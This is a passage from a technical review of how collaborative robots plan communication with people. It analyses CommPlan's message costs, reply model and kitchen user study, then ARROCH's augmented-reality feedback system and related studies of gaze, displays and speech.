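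Whenever the robot has spoken, the designer's hand-written model replaces the learned subgoal model. Suppose people leaving the pantry normally split evenly between stations 1 and 2. If the robot requests station 2, 80% comply and the rest choose as they would have anyway, so the probability of station 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If a message asks for a particular action rather than a destination, the designer replaces the policy instead. The effect can also last for several steps, which matters when the person hears a request while still gathering ingredients.

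CommPlan uses the same compliance values for everyone and never revises them, whereas the table-carrying robot of Nikolaidis and colleagues estimates each person's compliance from their reactions. CommPlan's values are more sensitive to context, but if a cook ignored three requests in a row, the robot would still give the fourth the same chance of working as the first. A designer could combine the two approaches by making compliance a hidden variable that also depends on the message, but the planner would then have more to compute in its 0.3 seconds.

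CommPlan models a person's replies with three probabilities. *Responsivity*, the probability that the person answers a question, is 0.9. The probability that the robot receives a true answer when the person does reply is also 0.9, because speech recognition makes mistakes; Unhelkar and colleagues do not expect people to lie. A question therefore brings a correct answer 81% of the time, a wrong one 9% of the time and no answer 10% of the time. The probability that the person says where they are going without being asked is 0.01. If this applies at every 0.3-second step, it amounts to about one unprompted statement every 30 seconds.

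These probabilities do not depend on what the person is doing, so the robot learns nothing about their destination when they fail to answer. In a real kitchen, someone busy with a sandwich may be more likely to miss a question than someone walking to the pantry, so silence would be a clue to where they are going. Unhelkar acknowledges that the probabilities may vary with the situation, but keeps them constant and leaves modeling the variation to later work.

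### What a message costs

Without a cost for speaking, the robot would have a reason to send any message with even a slight chance of helping. CommPlan therefore subtracts a cost that depends on how recently the robot last spoke. Written as a negative reward, it is

Rc = −ρa exp[(1 − t/h) log ρb]

where t is the time since the last message and h is the length of the "interruption interval" that follows each message. The minimum cost is ρa, and the robot pays exactly this once the interval is over. Unhelkar and colleagues call ρb the maximum cost.

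For the kitchen, CommPlan uses ρa = 1, ρb = 15 and h = 3 seconds. A second message sent immediately after the first has a cost of 15. After 1.5 seconds the exponent is half of log 15, so the cost is the square root of 15, or about 3.9. After 3 seconds the cost is 1. Each 0.3-second step within the interval lowers the cost by about 24%.

At t = 0, the formula gives ρa × ρb, which equals the intended maximum only because ρa is 1. If someone reused the formula with a minimum of 2 and kept ρb at 15, the cost would start at 30 instead of 15. A range from 2 to 15 requires a ρb of 7.5.

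*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot whose cost of asking is also highest just after a question but falls in a straight line. If CommPlan's cost fell from 15 to 1 in a straight line, it would be 8 halfway through the interval, about twice its actual value at that point. CommPlan's curve discourages an immediate follow-up as strongly as the straight line would, but its cost becomes low sooner. Unhelkar and colleagues argue that the cost should be nonlinear in tasks like theirs, but they do not measure whether CommPlan's curve matches how much people mind the robot speaking again.

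They also suggest giving different messages different costs. A designer who wants a polite robot could assign a higher cost to commands than to suggestions, or adjust the costs to suit the culture where the robot works.

In the kitchen, the robot's score also depends on whether it does what it announced. When it says it is going to station 3, it records that commitment, then gains points if it follows through and loses points if it does something else. If going elsewhere would save 20 points, the robot would break its word with a penalty of 5 but keep it with a penalty of 25, even if that meant waiting for the person to leave. A larger penalty therefore makes an announcement more like a promise and less like a forecast. Unhelkar and colleagues do not report the penalty they used.

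The robot should do what it announces, because people will only give way to announcements that usually turn out to be true. But CommPlan's compliance values are fixed, so its predictions leave out the chance that someone stops listening after a few broken announcements. The penalty for breaking an announcement partly makes up for this. The bonus for following through is riskier, because if it is larger than the points deducted for sending a message, the robot can gain points by announcing things that it was going to do anyway and that the person doesn't need to know.

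### A choice between asking, informing and silence

A constructed example shows how these numbers combine. The message costs and reply probabilities come from CommPlan, and the other figures are illustrative. The robot is heading for station 1 but could just as well fill the cup at station 2. The person is equally likely to be going to either station, and the team loses 20 points if both end up at the same one. The example assumes that the robot can announce either destination.

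If the robot says nothing, it has a 0.5 chance of a conflict, for an expected cost of 10.

If it asks, it pays 1 for the message. With probability 0.9 the person answers and the robot goes to the other station. One answer in ten is wrong, so the expected cost of a conflict is then 0.1 × 20 = 2. With probability 0.1 there is no answer, and the robot is back to an expected cost of 10. The total is

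1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.8

If the robot announces that it is going to station 1, it again incurs a penalty of 1. Half the time, the person was already going to station 2. Otherwise they have to change course, which we assume they do with probability 0.8. The remaining conflicts add an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, for a total of 3.

Informing is therefore slightly better than asking here, but only if the person is likely enough to give way. If they do so with probability p, informing has an expected penalty of 1 + 10 × (1 − p), which is less than the 3.8 for asking when p is above 0.72. Asking depends more on how well the robot hears. If it heard only seven in ten answers correctly, the expected penalty for asking would be 7.4, and informing would be better with any p above 0.36.

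The choice also changes with the timing and with what the robot has already seen:

| Option | At least 3 s after the last message, conflict chance 50% | Immediately after a message, conflict chance 50% | At least 3 s after the last message, conflict chance 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Ask | 3.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| Inform | 3 | 17 | 1.5 |

Immediately after another message, speaking carries a penalty of 15 points instead of 1, so silence is the best choice. The penalty then falls, and the 20 points at stake in a conflict soon outweigh it. Informing becomes better than silence again after about 0.7 seconds and asking after about 0.8, so the robot would stay quiet for less than one second in this case, even though the interruption interval is 3 seconds. A designer who wanted a longer pause would have to raise the penalty or lengthen the interval.

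In the last column, the robot has watched the person walk and is now fairly sure they are going to the other station. Asking is no longer worthwhile, since most answers would only confirm what the robot already expects. An announcement is still worthwhile in this example because it removes most of the remaining risk without depending on a reply. The example ignores any loss from committing to station 1, which would count against informing if the robot might want to change its plan.

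While the person is at the pantry, CommPlan scores a request for them to use station 2 the same way as an announcement, but the request leaves the robot free to change its plan. Once the person has left the pantry, the request has no effect in CommPlan's model, so in the first situation it carries a penalty of 11 points, one more than silence.

Asking helps in these cases only because the robot can act on the answer. If the cup at station 2 were already full, the robot might learn that the person was going to station 1 and still have nothing better to do than wait. *Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026) applies much the same value-of-information reasoning as Kaupp to teams of robots that talk to one another. By this reasoning, evidence has no value if it leaves the receiver's best choice unchanged, however much uncertainty it removes.

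### Planning movements and messages together

The example compares options at a single moment, but the robot could also speak later. If the arm needs four seconds to reach station 1, a robot that has just spoken can start moving and make its announcement after three seconds, when the penalty for a message has dropped from 15 to 1. By then it may have seen where the person is going and not need to speak. But if it waits too long, the person may have put the bread down at station 1. To weigh these possibilities, the robot has to plan several steps ahead.

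CommPlan's POMDP adds the person's hidden subgoal and a *communication state* to the task state. The communication state records the robot's latest message, the time since that message and any commitment the robot has made. Without this record, the model would not be Markovian, because the penalty for speaking depends on when the robot last spoke. The five possible subgoals multiply the number of states by five, and the communication state multiplies it by about another 150, taking it from 39,816 to about 31 million.

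The planner also has to deal with the fact that the robot cannot choose the person's actions. It averages over them, using the policy from the AMM:

P(s′ | s, x, aR) = Σ T(s′ | s, aR, aH) π(aH | s, x)

Here aR is the robot's action, aH is the person's, and the sum runs over everything the person might do. The visible situation s includes whatever the robot has said. If someone heading for station 1 steps left 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time, the robot's prediction weights the outcomes of those two actions by 0.8 and 0.2. CommPlan averages the task reward in the same way and then adds the negative reward for communication. The result is an ordinary POMDP with the robot as the only agent.

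The robot's belief in this POMDP consists of five probabilities, one for each subgoal, because it can observe everything else. At each step the robot reads its sensors, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, plans and acts.

CommPlan plans during the task because working out the best choice for 31 million states in advance would take a lot of computation. Nikolaidis and colleagues computed their robot's policy in advance, using a method that can handle hundreds of thousands of states. CommPlan uses a variant of DESPOT, an algorithm that searches forward from the current belief through a limited sample of possible futures. The robot has 0.3 seconds for each search, so its choices are approximate and some will be poor.

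CommPlan searches a single list of 13 options that includes both movements and messages. Planning the two separately would miss how they depend on each other. For example, an announcement about station 3 is useful only if the robot is going there, and going there may be a good idea only if the announcement will keep the person away.

### When the person cannot see what the robot sees

CommPlan assumes that both partners can see the whole state of the task and that only their intentions are hidden. In the kitchen, a motion-capture system tracked the person's hand, and the person could see the robot's arm and the cups. The robot's inform messages therefore describe only its own intent. The model does not cover a robot like Devin's, which swept a table while its partner was out of the room and had to tell them afterwards.

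*A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite situation, in which a simulated robot patrols a corridor and reports the colour of an alarm to an operator who cannot see it. The model, com-POMDP-IR, includes both the robot's belief about the alarm and its estimate of what the operator believes. The robot earns 10 points when it correctly registers that the alarm has a certain colour and that the operator thinks so too. If it is wrong about either, it loses 10β²/(1 − β²) points, where β is the designer's threshold for how sure the robot should be of each. A threshold of 0.8 gives a loss of about 18 points. A message is therefore useful when the operator's belief is likely to be out of date. CommPlan stores what the robot last said but does not track what the person now knows.

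With the threshold at 0.6, the robot could get the reward for agreement without ever looking at the alarm, because the alarm was usually red and the robot only had to report red once. The robot coped fairly well when 10% of its messages went missing, but at 30% it stopped reporting green, the less common colour. Com-POMDP-IR also cannot use messages from the operator, so the robot can inform but not ask. CommPlan lets the robot do both, but only about intentions. If the robot's partner had their own plans and also could not see everything, the robot would need to combine the two models, and the resulting POMDP would be harder to solve than either.

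### Replies, vocabulary and hand-set numbers

CommPlan assumes that the robot should always answer questions. This made no difference in the kitchen, because the one sentence the person could say wasn't a question. If the person could ask questions, the robot's answers could quickly go out of date, because it replans every 0.3 seconds. The penalty for breaking a commitment applies only to announcements, so the designer would have to decide whether it should also apply to answers.

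The small vocabulary also limits the exchange. The robot and the person can both share their intent, but the person can't turn down a request in words, explain why station 2 is inconvenient or suggest that the robot wait. The person can only go somewhere else or announce a different destination. The exchange therefore falls short of mixed initiative, even though the person may speak first.

Jian's robots face fewer restrictions of this kind. Much like CommPlan, they compare acting, sharing information, asking and staying silent by expected return, but they exchange ordinary sentences and each sees only part of the scene. Each robot treats what it hears as uncertain and has to work out what a phrase like "left of the red tree" refers to. The teams contain no people. Jian has built the core of the system but is still working on the full experiments. It is not yet known whether these comparisons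 stay reliable when language models propose both the messages and their meanings.

CommPlan's remaining weakness is that the designer sets so many of its numbers by judgement. In the worked example, lowering compliance from 0.8 to 0.7 is enough to make asking better than informing. Unhelkar and colleagues set the reply probabilities by rule of thumb and used the same values for every participant. They also found that the costs become harder to set as the number of possible messages grows.

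CommPlan's cost terms cover only part of the effort that communication requires of people. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists the effort of answering questions, giving instructions, demonstrating a task and supervising a robot that one does not trust, and finds that existing work models only some of this effort. CommPlan has no term for supervision, although a person who doubts the robot's announcements may spend more effort watching its arm than listening to them.

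Researchers can measure some of these costs instead of guessing them. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that interrupt people to learn about their task, and defines the cost of an interruption as the drop in the person's performance. The robot spoke from 1.2 to 5 metres away, either at the start of a trial or midway through. It asked an open question ("what is your goal?"), asked whether the goal contained a square, or named a complete sequence of shapes and asked if that was the goal. With the settings Unhelkar and colleagues chose for the kitchen, all of these interruptions would have the same cost.

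## CommPlan tested in a shared kitchen

Unhelkar and colleagues tested whether CommPlan's messages help people by having 15 participants prepare meals beside a Universal Robot 10, a robot arm with a gripper. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot: one that never spoke, one that followed hand-written rules about when to speak, and one that used CommPlan. CommPlan earned the best score, but the reasons for its lead are less certain.

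### The task and the setting

The person and the robot did the task CommPlan had been set up for, which was to make four sandwiches and four cups of juice as quickly as possible at stations they could not share. The ingredients were wooden toys and the juice was candy.

The robot spoke through a loudspeaker and listened with off-the-shelf speech recognition. The stations had numbered labels beside them so that both partners could use the same names. For safety, the arm stopped whenever it came within 10 cm of the person or the motion-capture system lost track of them. In the first case, it stayed still until the person moved away. Getting in each other's way therefore slowed the team down but did not put anyone in danger.

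Unhelkar and colleagues recruited the participants on the MIT campus. Their median age was 26, and six had used robots before. After a practice run, each person did two runs in a row with each version, with the order of the versions randomized. Each run took about a minute and a half, so the comparison is based on less than ten minutes of work per person.

### Three versions of the robot

All three versions used the same task model and the same learned model of how people behave when the robot is silent. The silent robot could therefore still predict where the person was going, choose which cup to fill next and wait when a station was likely to be busy. This makes it a fairly demanding baseline for CommPlan.

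The hand-crafted version could send the same six messages as CommPlan, but it chose them by four rules:

- Ask where the person is going if none of the five possible subgoals has a probability of 0.35 or more.
- Announce the next destination once the robot has selected its next activity.
- Request a station for the next sandwich if the person is at the pantry and the robot expects their activities to interfere.
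- Stay silent for three seconds after each message.

Under the first rule, the robot doesn't ask in the most obvious case for asking, when two subgoals are equally likely. Someone leaving the pantry with ingredients will go to station 1 or station 2, and if the robot gives each a probability of 0.5, both are above the threshold. The rule can only produce a question when at least three subgoals are still possible. A threshold of 0.6 would have covered the 50–50 case, but Unhelkar and colleagues do not describe trying other values.

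The hand-crafted robot was also at a disadvantage because rules chose its messages, while a planner whose model didn't include messages chose its movements. After the robot requested a sandwich at station 2, its predictions of the person's behaviour didn't take the request into account. It also had no penalty for announcing station 3 and then going elsewhere. CommPlan chose movements and messages together, from 13 options every 0.3 seconds, using a model with about 31 million states.

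### What the robot said and when

In a video of one session, the CommPlan robot begins by asking the person to make the next sandwich at station 2. It expects their movements to conflict and calculates that the benefit of changing the person's plan outweighs the penalty for speaking. The person goes to station 2, and the robot does not repeat the request, since doing so would bring little benefit.

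Later, the person goes to station 1. A robot that announced every move would speak here, but this one says nothing because it already has a strong belief about where the person is making the sandwich and can avoid them without communicating.

While filling the cup at station 4, the robot also makes the mistake of telling the person twice that it is going there. Unhelkar and colleagues call the second announcement redundant and attribute such errors to planning with a probabilistic model, which will sometimes lead to poor decisions.

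The compliance model may also encourage repetition. In the previous section's constructed example, one announcement left an expected loss of 2 points from people who did not give way. If the model gives a second announcement the same 80% chance of working on those people, repeating it cuts the expected loss by 1.6 points, and the penalty for repeating it is only 1 point once three seconds have passed. A real person who heard the first announcement and carried on has probably already decided what to do, so the second helps much less than the model predicts.

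### Rewards, times and ratings

| Measure | Silent | Hand-crafted rules | CommPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −292.2 ± 24.4 | −312.2 ± 19.5 | −236.4 ± 11.2 |
| Completion time (s) | 95.4 ± 4.0 | 98.7 ± 3.8 | 88.4 ± 2.8 |
| Messages from the robot | 0 | 4.4 ± 0.1 | 5.4 ± 0.3 |

The rewards are sums of penalties, so they are negative, and a number closer to zero is better. Unhelkar and colleagues compared the three robots with a Friedman test, which ranks each participant's results and checks whether some robots tend to rank higher. The rewards differed significantly (p = 0.01). In pairwise tests, CommPlan did better than the silent robot (p < 0.05) and the hand-crafted one (p < 0.01).

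Completion times followed the same order, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.11). Teams with CommPlan finished 7 seconds sooner on average than teams with the silent robot, which could be a real gain that the study was too small to confirm. *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) gives 80% as the conventional target for a study's chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. With 15 people, even a study that compares each person with themselves has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, often called medium.

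The rewards and run times suggest that CommPlan outscored the silent robot mainly by avoiding collisions. CommPlan's average run lasted about 295 steps of 0.3 seconds and lost 236.4 points. If the score contained only a fixed penalty per step and a penalty for collisions, the step penalty was at most 0.8 points. The silent robot's runs were about 23 steps longer, which explains at most 19 of the 56 points between the two. Collisions would have to account for the other 37 or more, about two-thirds of the gap. Since the safety stop was meant to prevent contact, a "collision" in the score presumably means that the arm and the person came too close. Unhelkar counts safety stops in earlier simulations of the kitchen but not in this experiment, where a count would have tested this explanation directly.

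The scores in the table do not include the penalty for speaking. Subtracting CommPlan's minimum penalty of 1 point per message would bring its score to about −242 and the hand-crafted robot's to about −317, so the order would stay the same.

Participants rated the three robots about the same. After working with each one, they rated nine statements about teamwork and safety on a seven-point scale. Seven of the statements had the same median rating for all three robots. For the other two, "The robot perceived accurately what my goals were" and "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time", the hand-crafted robot had a median of 6 and the others had 5. None of the differences was significant.

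Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that people could not perceive such small differences in completion time. The questionnaire can detect larger differences. In Unhelkar's ingredient-handover experiment, with only nine people, median ratings for "The robot and I worked well as a team" ranged from 2 to 6 across the robots. In the kitchen, even the silent robot had a median of 6 on that statement, which left little room for speech to raise the rating.

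### What the comparison supports

The comparison with the silent robot is the cleaner of the two because both versions planned their movements in the same way, and only CommPlan could also plan messages. Its higher reward is therefore good evidence that well-planned messages helped in this task.

CommPlan may have outperformed the hand-crafted robot because it chose better moments to speak or because it planned its movements around what it had said. The hand-crafted robot's threshold for asking may also have weakened its rules unnecessarily. The result supports CommPlan's whole method over this particular set of rules, but a robot with better rules, or one whose movement planner took its messages into account, might have performed closer to CommPlan.

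In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues gave the rules a better chance by tuning a rule-based robot's thresholds before comparing it with one that had learned when to request help from a remote operator. The robot that had learned still made more progress per request and reduced the operator's workload.

The robot with hand-crafted rules spoke about once every 22 seconds, less often than CommPlan's once every 16, so too much talking probably doesn't explain the rules' poor result. Li does compare many hand-crafted policies to a co-worker who keeps sending messages on Slack, in *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, MIT CSAIL's public account of the project. The number of messages also varied less with the hand-crafted rules, which suggests that the robot using them talked about as much to everyone, while CommPlan adjusted more to the person or the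 situation.

MIT CSAIL also reports that teams worked "more safely and efficiently" with CommPlan. That is a reasonable description of the overall score, because the reward combines safety and efficiency, but the experiment did not show an improvement in speed alone.

It also did not establish that speaking by the rules was worse than saying nothing. Unhelkar and colleagues cite the hand-crafted robot's "inferior performance" as evidence that a robot needs to use speech purposefully to benefit from it. The rules brought no visible benefit, but a significant Friedman test shows only that the three robots were not all equivalent. Hoffman and Zhao make a similar point about the analysis of variance, a related test. Pairwise tests are needed to show which robots differed, and Unhelkar and colleagues report none between the hand-crafted robot and the silent one.

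The gap between those two was 20 points. The ± figures are probably standard errors, because if they were standard deviations, the differences in completion time would almost certainly have been significant. If so, the uncertainty in the silent robot's average alone (24.4) is larger than the gap, so the rules may have done some harm, made no difference or helped slightly.

The study also cannot show which kind of message helped. CommPlan could ask, inform and command in the same run, and Unhelkar and colleagues report only the total number of messages. In the video session they describe, the robot makes a request and two announcements, but they mention no question. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from the robot influencing people or telling them its plans, and little from learning theirs. Rerunning the experiment with "Where are you going?" removed from CommPlan's options would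 show how much the question adds. Requests and announcements could be tested the same way, though separating all three would take more participants.

### Lessons for later robots

A designer can discourage the repeated announcements by adjusting the cost of speaking, for example by lengthening the three-second interval, but this also delays a second message that the person needs. Tuning by hand gets harder as the vocabulary grows, so Unhelkar and colleagues recommend algorithms that help with it. Later work has only partly followed this advice. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues still relies on minimum and maximum costs that its designers choose. The feeding robot in *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) instead predicts how much workload a question will cause, using a model learned from a user study.

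People also differ in how readily they answer, so Unhelkar and colleagues recommend estimating responsivity for each person before the task begins. A short practice session could provide a first estimate, but someone who normally answers 70% of questions would still have about a 15% chance of answering at least nine out of ten, so the robot would need to keep updating its estimate during the work.

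In the final survey, participants said they preferred "the communication back and forth", which Unhelkar and colleagues take as a reason to expand the robot's vocabulary. They do not report how many people said this. Defining the meaning of every sentence by hand would be impractical with a larger vocabulary, so they propose that future robots treat working out what words refer to and deciding what to say as a single problem.

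## Showing robot plans in augmented reality and taking human feedback

CommPlan's robot could say which station it was going to, but a winding route or the positions of three robots in other rooms are hard to describe in a sentence. Augmented reality (AR) can show this information over a person's view of their surroundings, on a tablet or a see-through headset. The same device can send the person's intent to the robots, using buttons or eye tracking.

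*ARROCH* (Chandan, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an augmented reality system that shows one person the plans of a team of delivery robots and takes the person's feedback. The robots bring objects from around an office to a storage room. They have no arms, so the person has to open the door for them while also doing their own work, a jigsaw puzzle on a computer. A tablet shows each robot as a 3D figure at its real position, even behind the closed door, with markers along its planned route. The person can use buttons in the corners to say that they can't help for a certain time, such as four minutes.

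ARROCH's display always shows the robots' plans, and the person decides when to look at it. The person can also give the robots feedback. Unlike CommPlan, ARROCH never calculates whether a message is worth interrupting the person.

### From a button press to a new plan

ARROCH first gives each robot a list of actions. For one delivery, the actions are loading the object, approaching the door, opening it, going through and unloading. The robot can't open the door, so it has to wait there for the person. A motion planner turns the current action into a route, which the tablet draws as the robot starts to follow it. ARROCH then checks for feedback, turns any it finds into a constraint, and plans again for the whole team. This loop repeats until every robot has finished.

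The constraints are rules in a logic programming language. For example, Chandan and colleagues keep robots out of area A with

`:- in(A,I), area(A), step(I).`

The rule has nothing to the left of the ":-", so the planner must reject any plan in which everything on the right is true. Here, that means any plan with a robot in area A at step I. The person chooses from a list of options that the designers wrote in advance, and the software supplies the matching rule, which the person never sees.

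Finding the best joint plan for many robots can take too long. ARROCH instead plans for each robot separately, then revises one plan at a time while treating the others as fixed. The result may not be the best joint plan, but it is ready soon enough for the robots to use.

Suppose a robot has two objects left to deliver. Fetching one and bringing it to the door takes one minute, and fetching the other takes four. The robot plans to fetch the nearer one first. The person sees this on the tablet and presses the button for "busy for four minutes". Under the old plan, the robot would reach the door after one minute, wait for three, and arrive with the second object after eight minutes. If it fetches the farther object first, it reaches the door just as the person becomes free and arrives with the other object after five minutes. (These times are illustrative and leave out unloading.)

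Unlike CommPlan, which allows for misheard answers, ARROCH treats a button press as certain. This is simpler but makes the feedback rigid. The person might have been willing to get up for an urgent delivery, but the robots can't ask. They also can't make a counter-offer, as a robot can in the spoken negotiation of MICoBot, a later system.

### Was it the display or the feedback?

Chandan and colleagues compared ARROCH in simulation with a version that showed the robots' plans but took no feedback, and with one that had no AR communication. With ARROCH, the simulated person opened the door least often and the team finished soonest, whatever the number of robots. ARROCH lost its speed advantage only when the person was very unlikely to open the door on seeing a robot outside (a probability below 0.1). The version without communication was then faster, because its simulated person regularly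 got up to check the door whether or not a robot was waiting.

That exception shows how much the results depend on rules the researchers wrote for the simulated person. They assumed that someone who can see the robots is more likely to open the door when more robots are waiting. They also assumed that someone about to concentrate on their own work will say so 90% of the time, but real people may forget to press the button.

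The group had already built most of this system two years earlier. *Negotiation-based Human-Robot Collaboration via Augmented Reality* (Chandan, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2019) used the same loop of display, feedback and replanning on the same delivery task. In simulation, the last robot finished about 7% sooner with feedback than without it, over 100 trials of each. The combined time of the person and the three robots fell by a similar amount (p < 0.001). The 2021 work added the comparison with no communication, tests with different numbers of robots and less helpful people, and an open-source simulator.

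In the experiment with real people, 11 students worked with three robots. Each student did one trial with ARROCH and one with a laptop map showing the robots' positions and routes. The combined completion time was significantly lower with ARROCH (p between 0.01 and 0.05). The whole team finished within 950 seconds in most ARROCH trials but in fewer than half of the map trials. With ARROCH, participants also found it easier to keep track of the robots, felt less distracted and enjoyed the work more (p < 0.001 for each), but did not find the task significantly less mentally demanding.

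ARROCH showed the robots in place and also took feedback, while the map did neither. The map came from Rviz, a tool that robot developers use, and participants with no robotics background often had trouble reading it. The result supports ARROCH over that map, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the person give feedback.

The 2021 paper may well describe the same trials as the 2019 paper, so it is probably not a second confirmation of the 2019 system. Both papers report the same number of participants, age range, split of seven men and four women, and pattern of questionnaire results. The 2019 paper's p-value for the combined time, 0.011, also fits the range given in the 2021 paper.

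### Using gaze as the person's message

Pressing a button interrupts the person's work. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework* (Chan, Crouch and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that instead tracks where the person looks, since people usually look at an object before they pick it up. A robot arm and a person wearing an AR headset moved 15 blocks to two zones on the other side of a table. If the person looked at one block continuously for 0.8 seconds, the robot inferred that they were about to take it.

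The headset showed the robot's intent with traffic-light colours. When the robot chose a block and a zone, both turned yellow. For the next three seconds the person could still take the block, and if the robot inferred from their gaze that they wanted it, it picked another. The chosen block and zone then turned red to show that the robot was committed and about to move.

Each of 37 participants worked with the full system, with the display only, with gaze only, and with neither. Participants made a picking error when they took a block that the robot had committed to, and a placing error when they used the same zone as the robot at the same time.

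| Average | Display and gaze | Display only | Gaze only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing errors per trial | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| Picking errors per trial | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| "Predictable" (10-point scale) | 7.16 | 6.38 | 5.22 | 4.73 |
| "Reliable" (10-point scale) | 8.19 | 6.81 | 7.08 | 7.24 |
| "Worked fluently together" (7-point scale) | 5.73 | 5.43 | 4.67 | 5.05 |

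Chan and colleagues conclude that the full system improved efficiency, trust and fluency. Their evidence for efficiency is a drop in placing errors, which was significant compared with both the gaze-only condition (p = 0.015) and the neither condition (p < 0.001). The task took about three minutes in every condition, so the system did not save time. The study's design also partly explains the drop in errors, because the robot chose its zone at random to prevent guessing and only the display revealed the choice in advance.

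The significant differences in the trust ratings were mostly about communication. Participants rated the full system significantly more predictable, informative and communicative, and better at providing feedback, than the system with neither ability. The differences for "dependable" and "reliable", which are closer to what people usually mean by trust, were not significant. On fluency, the full system did significantly better than the gaze-only system (p = 0.022) but not significantly better than the system with neither ability, and Chan and colleagues call this weak support.

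For two-way communication, the important comparison is between the full system and the display alone, because it shows what the robot gained by reading the person's intent. The researchers reported no significant difference between the two in errors, trust or fluency. They suspect the eye tracking was at fault, since only about half of the robot's predictions matched the block the person picked. The task may also have left little room for gaze tracking to help. With 15 blocks on the table, the two partners seldom went for the same one, and people made only about one picking error every two trials even when the robot neither showed its intent nor read theirs.

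Gaze may be more useful when the person has to tell the robot what they want. *GEAR* (2025), a system for assembling objects with a robot, replaces a touchscreen with gaze. In a study with 30 people, it reduced workload, particularly in complex tasks, but nearly half of the participants preferred the touchscreen, which they knew from daily life.

### Screens, speech and movement compared

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, tested how well a robot's signals convey its intent, without human feedback to the robot. In an online study, they showed 210 people short clips of a four-legged robot near pedestrians and asked what the robot would do next. Without a signal, about 14% of answers were right. Body movements such as leaning into a turn raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Combining signals that agreed made people somewhat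 more confident than a single text or speech signal did, but no more accurate.

Text and speech had an advantage because they named the action in nearly the same words as the answer options. The researchers also enlarged the robot's display in the videos, and viewers had nothing to do but watch. The study is therefore better evidence that people understand plain words than that a passer-by would notice them on a real robot.

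People who saw no signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7 even though they were nearly always wrong. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. Some clips gave conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left. Confidence fell more when body movement contradicted another signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Cohen and colleagues found the overall effect of conflict smaller than expected, since confidence did not drop below its level without a signal. This is not very reassuring, because people without a signal were already far too confident. Differences in trust were not significant.

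Busy people respond differently. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), a robot brought drinks to 24 people playing a typing game. Speech was highly effective at getting their attention, but they found a picture on the robot's screen the clearest way to show which of two cups was theirs. The robot also played a sound on arrival, so the picture did not have to attract attention by itself.

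A display is therefore better than speech at showing *which* and *where*, and it can do this for several robots at once. It also stays available, so the timing of a message matters less.

A robot can also use its movement to change a person's plan. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had 30 people carry an object towards a mobile robot that could meet them at any of four places. Despite the name, visual proactivity involves no screen. The robot predicts where the person is going and, if another meeting place is closer to itself, steers towards a mixture of the two:

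target = γ × (place closest to the robot) + (1 − γ) × (person's predicted place)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the directions in which the person and the robot are heading. If γ is 0.7 and the places are 2 metres apart, the robot aims for a point 1.4 metres from the person's choice and 0.6 metres from its own. Unlike legible motion, steering for a point between the two places may leave the robot's goal unclear. One participant thought at first that the robot was going to the wrong place. If the person keeps going the same way, the robot can slow down and ask which of the two places they want.

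Bo and colleagues report that the person switched to the robot's preferred place without a word in 54% of the trials they analysed. In 30% the robot gave way, and in 16% it had to ask. They inferred the switches from the shape of people's paths but do not report how often similar paths occurred with robots that weren't trying to influence anyone. Participants thought this robot contributed more to fluency than one that only followed them (p < 0.001), but its trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average. Bo and colleagues' claim of better task efficiency is therefore based on participants' impressions.

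### What a display asks of the person

The person has to hold a tablet or wear a headset, and the system has to track that device's exact position, or it will draw the robots in the wrong places. The person also has to look at the display, which takes attention from everything else.

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, measured where that attention goes, using a fairer baseline than ARROCH's laptop map. Thirty people searched a cluttered room with a robot dog, half of them with an AR headset and half with a phone map that held the same information. The researchers stopped the task three times to ask about the robot and the surroundings. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with AR knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone. But the people with AR were not measurably better than those with the phone at saying what the robot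 would do next, even though the headset drew its planned path on the floor.

AR did not make people more aware of hazards either. Headset users spent 35% of their viewing time on the headset's small map, while phone users spent 65% on the phone. Headset users spent the difference looking at the graphics floating in the room. Both groups looked at the room itself about 30% of the time.

Overlays can also cover things the person needs to see. In a mock warehouse task with 34 people, *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that information floating around a robot made the work faster only if the system turned it transparent whenever it covered a label or object. With this feature, people were 61% faster on the steps that required a clear view of the real world.

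A display that is always on therefore still takes up people's attention, and ARROCH's designers later tried to reduce this burden. Chandan, Albertson and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Visualization Policies of Augmented Reality for Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a system called VARIL to choose which robots and routes to show at each moment. It learned from 6,000 examples in which an expert switched parts of the display on or off. Twenty-five people then worked with 12 robots in a simulated warehouse. Teams finished significantly sooner with VARIL than with ARROCH's full display, and participants found it less distracting. The expert was one of the researchers, so VARIL learned what one person who knew the system well thought a worker should see. It cannot learn whether a particular worker wants to see more or less.

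## MICoBot: negotiating who does which step of a household task

ARROCH's robots plan around a busy person but can't negotiate with them. To negotiate, a robot must be able to answer a request with a different proposal.

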